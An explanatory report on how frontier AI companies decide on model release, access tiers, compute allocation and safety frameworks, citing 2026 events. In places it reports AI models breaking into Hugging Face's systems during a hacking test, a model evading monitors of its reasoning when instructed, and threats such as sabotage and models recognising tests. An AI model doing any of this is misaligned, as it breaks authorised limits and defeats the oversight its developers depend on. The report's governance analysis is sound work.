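# How frontier AI developers decide on release, access, computing capacity and governance, and how to judge their plans

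## What a developer has to settle before it offers AI to the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They offer general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software, rather than a single job such as reading X-rays. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to company practice written for that year's AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition the standard rises as models improve, so a model that qualified when the guide came out would not count today.

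ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and more than 100 million of its users paid, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. If each account is one person, roughly one human being in seven uses ChatGPT each week, and about one user in twelve pays. In February OpenAI reported 50 million paying users, excluding business customers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report on the announcement that Faisal covers, puts those at a further 9 million, so the paying total has grown by about 70 percent since February. Other companies also build OpenAI's models into their own software, and earlier in 2026 OpenAI put that traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A token is the unit of text that models read and write and that developers bill by, roughly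 a short word or part of one. In June 2026 OpenAI promised "a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine as able as a person across most intellectual work) for everyone on Earth.

Before it offers a new model to the public, a developer has to settle four matters. It has to decide whether to release the model outside the company, and in what form. It also has to decide who gets access to which version, and with what limits. It has to divide its compute, the processing capacity of its AI chips, among everyone inside and outside the company who wants some. Finally, it has to settle who has the authority to make these choices and, if necessary, to call a halt.

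### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company wrote about most of the stages as it went through them.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training first adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards the better attempts. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For the first time at the company, other AI models did a significant part of the supervising.

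Frontier developers work under a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Testing of Astra started well before the model was ready, and OpenAI wrote in an early notice that it could not rule out that level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into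 working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, comes between testing and release. Outsiders see little of this stage, and some models never leave it. The UK government guide warned in 2023 that a high-risk model at this stage could do damage inside the company or be stolen. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking skill, other unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to better secure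 the environment in which its models run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the changes. The company encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions and restrictions, before staff could use it.

OpenAI spent the last weeks before release on safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking accounts. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests it didn't refuse still had to get past filters and monitors. The risk that remains with all safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and a developer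 that decides to release a model is judging that risk acceptable. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It also reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read this reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

Developers also weigh marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. The size of that risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. Because the year is fixed, a dangerous ability still counts after rivals have released models that share it. If the baseline were whatever is currently available, each release would make the next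 one look safer.

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. The company staggered the release by access tier, a class of users who get a given model with given safeguards and usage limits. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, got Astra first, and subscribers to the paid ChatGPT plans followed within days. For advanced security work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. This is a trusted access tier, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions on sensitive work.

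Most people use a model like Astra through an app. Businesses and programmers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model, and they pay by the token. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so summarizing a 50,000-token report in 2,000 tokens costs about 60 cents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for programmers, lists five settings for how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which also takes chip time.

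### How one decision forces the next

Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, uses the same kind of chips as training. People measure compute in operations, chip-hours, money or electrical power. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025, up from 0.2 in 2023. After OpenAI opened Astra to all paying users, demand exceeded capacity within days, and on 10 September the company paused sales of its $200-a-month plan, which put the most strain on its systems. Existing subscribers kept their accounts. The company's head of product called the pause the smallest step that would keep access as broad as possible.

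The $200 plan came with 20 times the usage of the $20 plan. Such allowances are rate limits, which cap how much a user may ask of a model in a given time, and they are the usual way to share out scarce capacity. So within about a week, a decision to release a demanding model to a wide public became a decision about who would benefit from it. Only people who had subscribed in time could keep using Astra heavily. The launch plan did not include users of the free version, who were the great majority.

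Safety measures also use computing capacity. OpenAI runs a monitor over all of Astra's work that involves outside tools, which the *Safety overview* describes as having "significant compute cost". At least until more chips arrive, using chips to check the model's behaviour leaves fewer to serve customers.

This overlap makes a company's motives hard for outsiders to judge. Osmonbekov writes that OpenAI at first gave Astra to only a handful of enterprise customers to gain time to add capacity. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* attributes the delay to the model's hacking ability and the Hugging Face break-in. Both may well be right, but the reason matters because a limit imposed for safety ought to stay until the safeguards improve, while one imposed for lack of chips can be lifted as soon as the company has them.

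Dots, a ChatGPT feature that acts on a user's behalf without waiting for instructions, shows the sequence in reverse. OpenAI launched it in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month or more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that it was compute-intensive and that starting small would help the company learn how people used it. The company then began to send tasks to models that need less computing power, and released one that costs about a seventh as much as Astra on demanding everyday tasks, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. On 2 December it opened Dots to the $20 plan. Cheaper inference widened access, but only to paying subscribers, as the plans in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are all paid. Europeans had waited longer than Americans because regulatory approval took extra time.

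Someone has to rank these competing uses of the chips, and it matters whether that person is responsible for revenue, research or safety. A company may also let outsiders observe its work. The closest observer is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's. This access may let the evaluator see a decision coming, but it doesn't by itself give them the power to stop it.

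### Hosted models and published weights

A model offered through an app or an API is hosted, meaning that its weights stay on servers the developer controls. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta and several Chinese developers have done with many of their models. The UK government guide lists the choice between an API and open publication among the questions that need more care as models grow more capable. The main reason is that a developer can withdraw access to an API but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

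A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can add a filter, close an account, cut an allowance or withdraw the model overnight. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot control the copies other people download. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to those copies. The model's training to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, but anyone with the skill and some computing power can train it away. If researchers find a dangerous ability six months later, the developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall the copies. Because a developer can publish a hosted model later but cannot undo publication, it has a reason to wait when test results are unclear.

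There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. People who have them can study the model closely, run it without sending their data to anyone, and keep using it after the company retires it. If comparable weights are already public, releasing another set adds little risk.

Hosting a model is also less reversible than it sounds. If a model has helped an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's network, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the developer withdraws the model. Customers also come to rely on what they have. Altman apologised to subscribers who had waited only days for Astra. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that in October the company cancelled a cut in allowances on the $200 plan, which it had announced a month before. The notes give no reason, but taking something away from paying users is harder than never having offered it. Finally, a thief could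 steal a hosted model's weights and publish them, which is presumably why 11 of the 12 company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include measures to secure the weights.

### Where the present arrangements come from

The practice of releasing a model in steps goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it published only a small version at first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full weights in November. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but says it led the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each and the developer can learn from its use. Altman is judging his own company's strategy, and GPT-2 was too weak to test it severely. The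 steps have also changed since then. OpenAI released Astra to successive classes of user and kept the weights, whereas it released GPT-2 in successive sizes and could not take back the full model once it was published.

Safety frameworks followed in 2023. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. A month later, the UK government published a guide describing the main parts: thresholds set in advance, protections tied to each threshold, and preparations to pause if the protections are not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve and conditions for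 halting development in eight.

All of this was voluntary at first. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and signatories of its accompanying code of practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the developer still sets the thresholds in it.

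## From test results to a release decision

Each company writes its own safety framework, but they follow much the same order. A developer names the harms it wants to prevent and describes the levels of ability at which a model could help cause them. It tests each new model against those levels and adds safeguards where the model comes close. Then it estimates the residual risk, decides whether to release, records its reasons, and checks after release whether they still hold. The companies differ over how severe a harm must be to count, how much a test score can prove, and what to do when a rival has already released a model that is just as dangerous.

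### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the framework that California law requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU's code of practice calls for. A second document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks and sometimes goes further than the law requires.

The two frameworks set different thresholds for severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage or losses. The 2025 version of the company's own Preparedness Framework counts only thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If a model materially contributed to a cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people, the harm would therefore be severe under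 the first framework but not the second.

OpenAI applies the legal definition to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It has no working tiers for manipulation yet and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. Those for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons are the most developed. In shortened form they are:

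| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, relative to the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
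| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human help |

Reaching a tier does not bar a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after it had reached the "Critical" threshold, which has almost the same wording as the top cyber tier.

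OpenAI can't directly test whether a novice would manage to build a weapon with a model's help, so it uses proxy tasks and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a new tier. A lower score can help rule that tier out, while a higher one only leads to further investigation, which may include red-teaming (experts trying to get dangerous results out of the model), outside consultations and slower tests by third parties.

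The company also treats any one-off result as a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that breaks into 20 of 100 test systems in OpenAI's own trial might break into 40 once outsiders give it better tools or instructions. This makes it harder to rule out a tier based on low scores, so OpenAI adds safety margins. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having done so, even without direct evidence.

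OpenAI chooses a model's tier by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how sound the tests were, rather than relying on a single score. This is sensible because Astra, for example, may have seen the answers to the public hacking test in training, so the company would have learned very little from a rule tied only to its perfect score. But relying on judgment also means that two careful people could put a model in different tiers based on the same results.

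Residual risk is even harder to estimate. When OpenAI tested Astra with trick requests for help with cyberattacks, 8.5 in 100 got past the model's training. Suppose a filter then stops nine in ten of those (an invented figure), so that fewer than one request in 100 succeeds. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 57 percent chance that at least one will work. The real risk could be much lower, because the company can close accounts that keep trying, or much higher, because wording that gets past the model's training may also get past the filter. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of the harm against the strength of the safeguards, but it publishes no figure for the risk it would accept.

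If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. After release, it watches for misuse and incidents, and at least every six months it considers whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

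### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and the policy contains no casualty figure. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

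The policy has four capability thresholds, two of them for weapons. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The third threshold covers misalignment, where a model with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

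For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do whatever other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. For new biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing filters and other protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends far more for the industry, saying each developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably take security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of the research institute RAND. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to adequate safeguards regardless of what its rivals did, but Anthropic now says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

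Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, then explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI's legal framework requires the residual risk to be acceptable but has no step for weighing it against benefits.

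Anthropic's August report on misalignment, *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument on eight claims. Two of them are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An outsider who disagrees with the argument can at least identify which claim they think is wrong.

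Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also made the more serious disclosure that filters against biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Any estimate of residual risk assumes that the safeguards are operating, but this one was off for a large number of conversations.

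The policy also includes commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It drops that commitment once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. If rivals are close behind and have weak protections, which is the case that most resembles a race, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

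### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework cover the same steps. Both companies revise these documents, so the table gives the 2025 versions.

| Step | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
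| Thresholds | "Critical capability levels" for each risk | Moderate, high or critical, according to how far the model would enable a specific catastrophe |
| Tests | Early-warning tests, with alert levels below the threshold | Threat scenarios, with tests of how much the model helps an attacker |
| Decision | General release only after a governance body accepts a written safety case | No release at high risk until safeguards lower it; a halt to development at critical risk |
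| Internal use | Safety case also for large-scale internal use, where a model reaches certain levels in AI research | Access for a small group only, at high or critical risk |

Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If an attacker could do the same with a rival's model, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, so the company's assessment accounts for marginal risk from the start. Google DeepMind's procedure is closer to Anthropic's because it relies on a written argument, but Google DeepMind ties that argument to the release of a particular model.

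### One invented model, two procedures

A hypothetical model is moderately good at hacking. Its developer tests it on 40 copies of an ordinary company network, and it breaks into 14 of them from start to finish without help. It fails against all ten hardened systems. It also finds real flaws in widely used software, but usually needs a person to turn them into working attacks.

Suppose OpenAI treats a score of ten networks out of 40 as a sign that a model may be in tier 2. This model scored 14, so staff gather more evidence. They may decide that they cannot rule out tier 2, because 14 is a lower bound and criminals with better tools could reach 20. The company would then add filters, monitoring and account checks, and hold the model back if the remaining risk was too high. But staff could instead argue that the test networks were not "reasonably hardened", because no security team was watching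 them, and that the model therefore belongs in tier 1, where ordinary safeguards are enough. Staff would reach either conclusion by judging the evidence as a whole.

At Anthropic, the same result would cross no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. It would still count as evidence on misalignment, since a model that can break into networks has more ways to commit sabotage. Anthropic also has a usage policy that applies to all customers, and separate documents cover the legal requirements it has to meet on cyber risk. It might therefore end up with the same filters as OpenAI, but its main safety policy would not make release depend on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission of cyber risk from the core threats "odd". Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal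 with them.

Suppose the developer keeps the model in-house and lets it run large-scale research without supervision. Anthropic would have to include the model in its next Risk Report. If it found that the model posed significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those it had already analysed, it would also have to publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI applies its legal framework to internal use only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model might get round human oversight. Anthropic's policy therefore requires less than OpenAI's on this model's hacking if the company sells it, but more on its research if the company keeps it in-house.

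A rival's release could also change the outcome. If anyone can download an equally skilled model, then a literal reading of OpenAI's tier 1 would include the model being tested, because the help it offers is "equivalent to publicly available resources". The biological tiers are less open to that reading because tier 2 compares a model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic similarly fixes its baseline for new biological weapons at the best models of 2023.

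### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). In the second, AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation rather than extra staff or chips, and seems likely to accelerate further.

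Doubling the rate of progress can require more than twice the usual algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's worked example, a developer in a normal year triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because yearly gains multiply, the combined gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress.

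Researchers would have to speed up by more than the rate of progress does, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power does not grow any faster, doubling the rate of improvement takes roughly four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the latter estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The model is very simple, but it explains why Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

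Anthropic struggled to say whether it had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold as then worded, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its Risk Report that month rated the danger from automated research as very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported this rating. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to specify that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

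The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted material, concluded from METR's wider findings that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

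Anthropic was about to list its shares, so its change of position appeared in filings for investors. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it said that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it wrote in a filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements can both be true, because the policy counts acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. As Zinner points out, by the time tests reveal faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But when a company acts on forecasts, outsiders have to trust them, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

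Just before the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of that report, does not specify which part. The most likely candidates are the plans attached to the automated-research threshold. These include ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, logs of all critical development work that AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and internal red-teaming that finds more weaknesses than paid outside testers do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a version of this red-teaming for its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model.

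The finding could also make outside review mandatory. Anthropic must send a Risk Report to at least one external reviewer if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The November finding is based on future models, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies to any existing model.

*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the 2 November filing, reports that Anthropic is considering revising the policy to keep humans in control, and does not plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without meaningful human oversight. It adds that sceptics may see such statements as promotion, since a prospectus also advertises the company. But promotion is not a sufficient explanation, because METR, an outside group with access to internal data, had already found the claim of rapid acceleration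 credible.

### Objections and the developers' replies

Most thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "substantial" and "significantly", which leave room for a company to decide that a model falls just short. Anthropic replies that AI is changing too fast for it to say in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, saying that they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often. OpenAI does set scores in advance, but its Frontier Governance Framework does not include them.

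The dispute over automated research suggests that a numerical threshold would not be enough. Anthropic's threshold was a factor of two, and informed people still disagreed at 1.97 because they also had to judge how to measure progress and how much of it to credit to AI. Publishing the threshold scores would still be useful, since outsiders could then see when a company changed them.

Even a well-reasoned judgment is of limited use to the public if nobody outside can check it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a real concern if the evidence describes how to do research faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose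 that redactions affected them. Anthropic also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. OpenAI's framework is looser on outside review, since the company "may" consult outside experts but does not have to.

Marginal-risk reasoning raises a different problem, because small increases can add up. Suppose each new model raises overall risk by 5 percent over what is already on the market, and each developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 63 percent higher, though nobody approved an increase of that size. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge for itself that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its own protections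 stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic defends going ahead by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace, and lose its ability to do safety research. Its policy partly limits this argument. If Anthropic judges that the industry poses a high risk and cites its own small share to justify going ahead, it must say so, compare itself with its competitors and report what it did to push for regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make drift easier to see, but they do not prevent it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would bind every developer and include risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI-driven research. He considers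 a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

The frameworks cover internal deployment least thoroughly. Companies developed them around product releases, but a model that does much of a company's research can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Anthropic's policy lets it start using such a model before publishing the analysis, which is due within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The company does review models before internal deployment, and its August report describes how. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. But outsiders usually learn the results of these internal checks only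 after staff have started using the model. Anthropic warned investors in November that as Claude takes on more of its development work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes".

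## Access tiers and who gets which version of a model

A developer can judge a model safe enough for a power company's security team but too dangerous for the general public. Access tiers let the developer give the model to the security team without releasing it to everyone. Each tier sets which model users get, its safeguards and usage limit, which tools the model may use, what users have to prove about themselves, how long the developer keeps records of their work, and how the developer responds if they break the rules.

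Defense Access, Anthropic's tier for people who do security work, has most of these parts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an independent researcher to show a government photo ID, and the researcher may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic then relaxes the cybersecurity filters on its Claude models for the researcher, but not the biology filters. It keeps the researcher's data to look for misuse, and if it sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

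Other tiers depend on price. A more expensive plan provides more usage, but it doesn't by itself loosen a model's restrictions on writing cyberattacks. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to its specialised cyber model. Both kinds of tier apply to many people. Anthropic doesn't offer its verification programme on the free plan, and a verified researcher on the cheapest paid plan can use the Mythos models only by buying extra credits. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reports losing trusted access in July 2026 only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan.

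### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

An ordinary ChatGPT user gets a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords, along with automated filters that look for other signs of an attack. These filters can't determine a user's intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the flaws or from a criminal who plans to use them. OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 so that defenders would get fewer refusals on such work.

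An individual applies through ChatGPT and completes an identity check. An organisation uses a separate form, and OpenAI may ask about its security skills, its planned work and the account it will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is about usefulness rather than danger, so two equally trustworthy applicants could get different answers.

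Approved users can use the model to analyse malware, sort reported flaws by urgency, take apart compiled software and check that a patch works, but only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The safeguards still block credential theft, techniques for hiding inside a network, the release of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Ordinary approval covers internal work only, so a security company can't resell the access or build it into a product. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI made an exception in June for vetted vendors in a new partner programme.

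On 7 May 2026 OpenAI added a third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, above ordinary GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 with trusted access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the ordinary version declined and offered to write a scanner for affected software. The trusted-access version wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined the next request, to run the attack against a live address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and broke into a test service.

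A request to attack a live address looks the same whether or not the user owns the address. OpenAI therefore relies on what it knows about the customer, and GPT-5.5-Cyber came with stronger verification and closer monitoring. OpenAI trained the first version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, which provides general-purpose models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red, which provides specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

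| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still leads it to refuse. Blue is meant for more routine defensive work, which the test didn't measure. For the advanced requests, OpenAI had to train a different model. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the latest, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November, at first for a small number of approved customers. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which addresses a different danger, that a permissive model will attack more than its user asked it to.

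### Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It first gave access to a small group. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that would use the model for defence, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its own access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

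The published criteria for Glasswing described kinds of organisation but did not set a standard for applicants to meet. For later rounds, Anthropic gave priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. In early June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to over 200.

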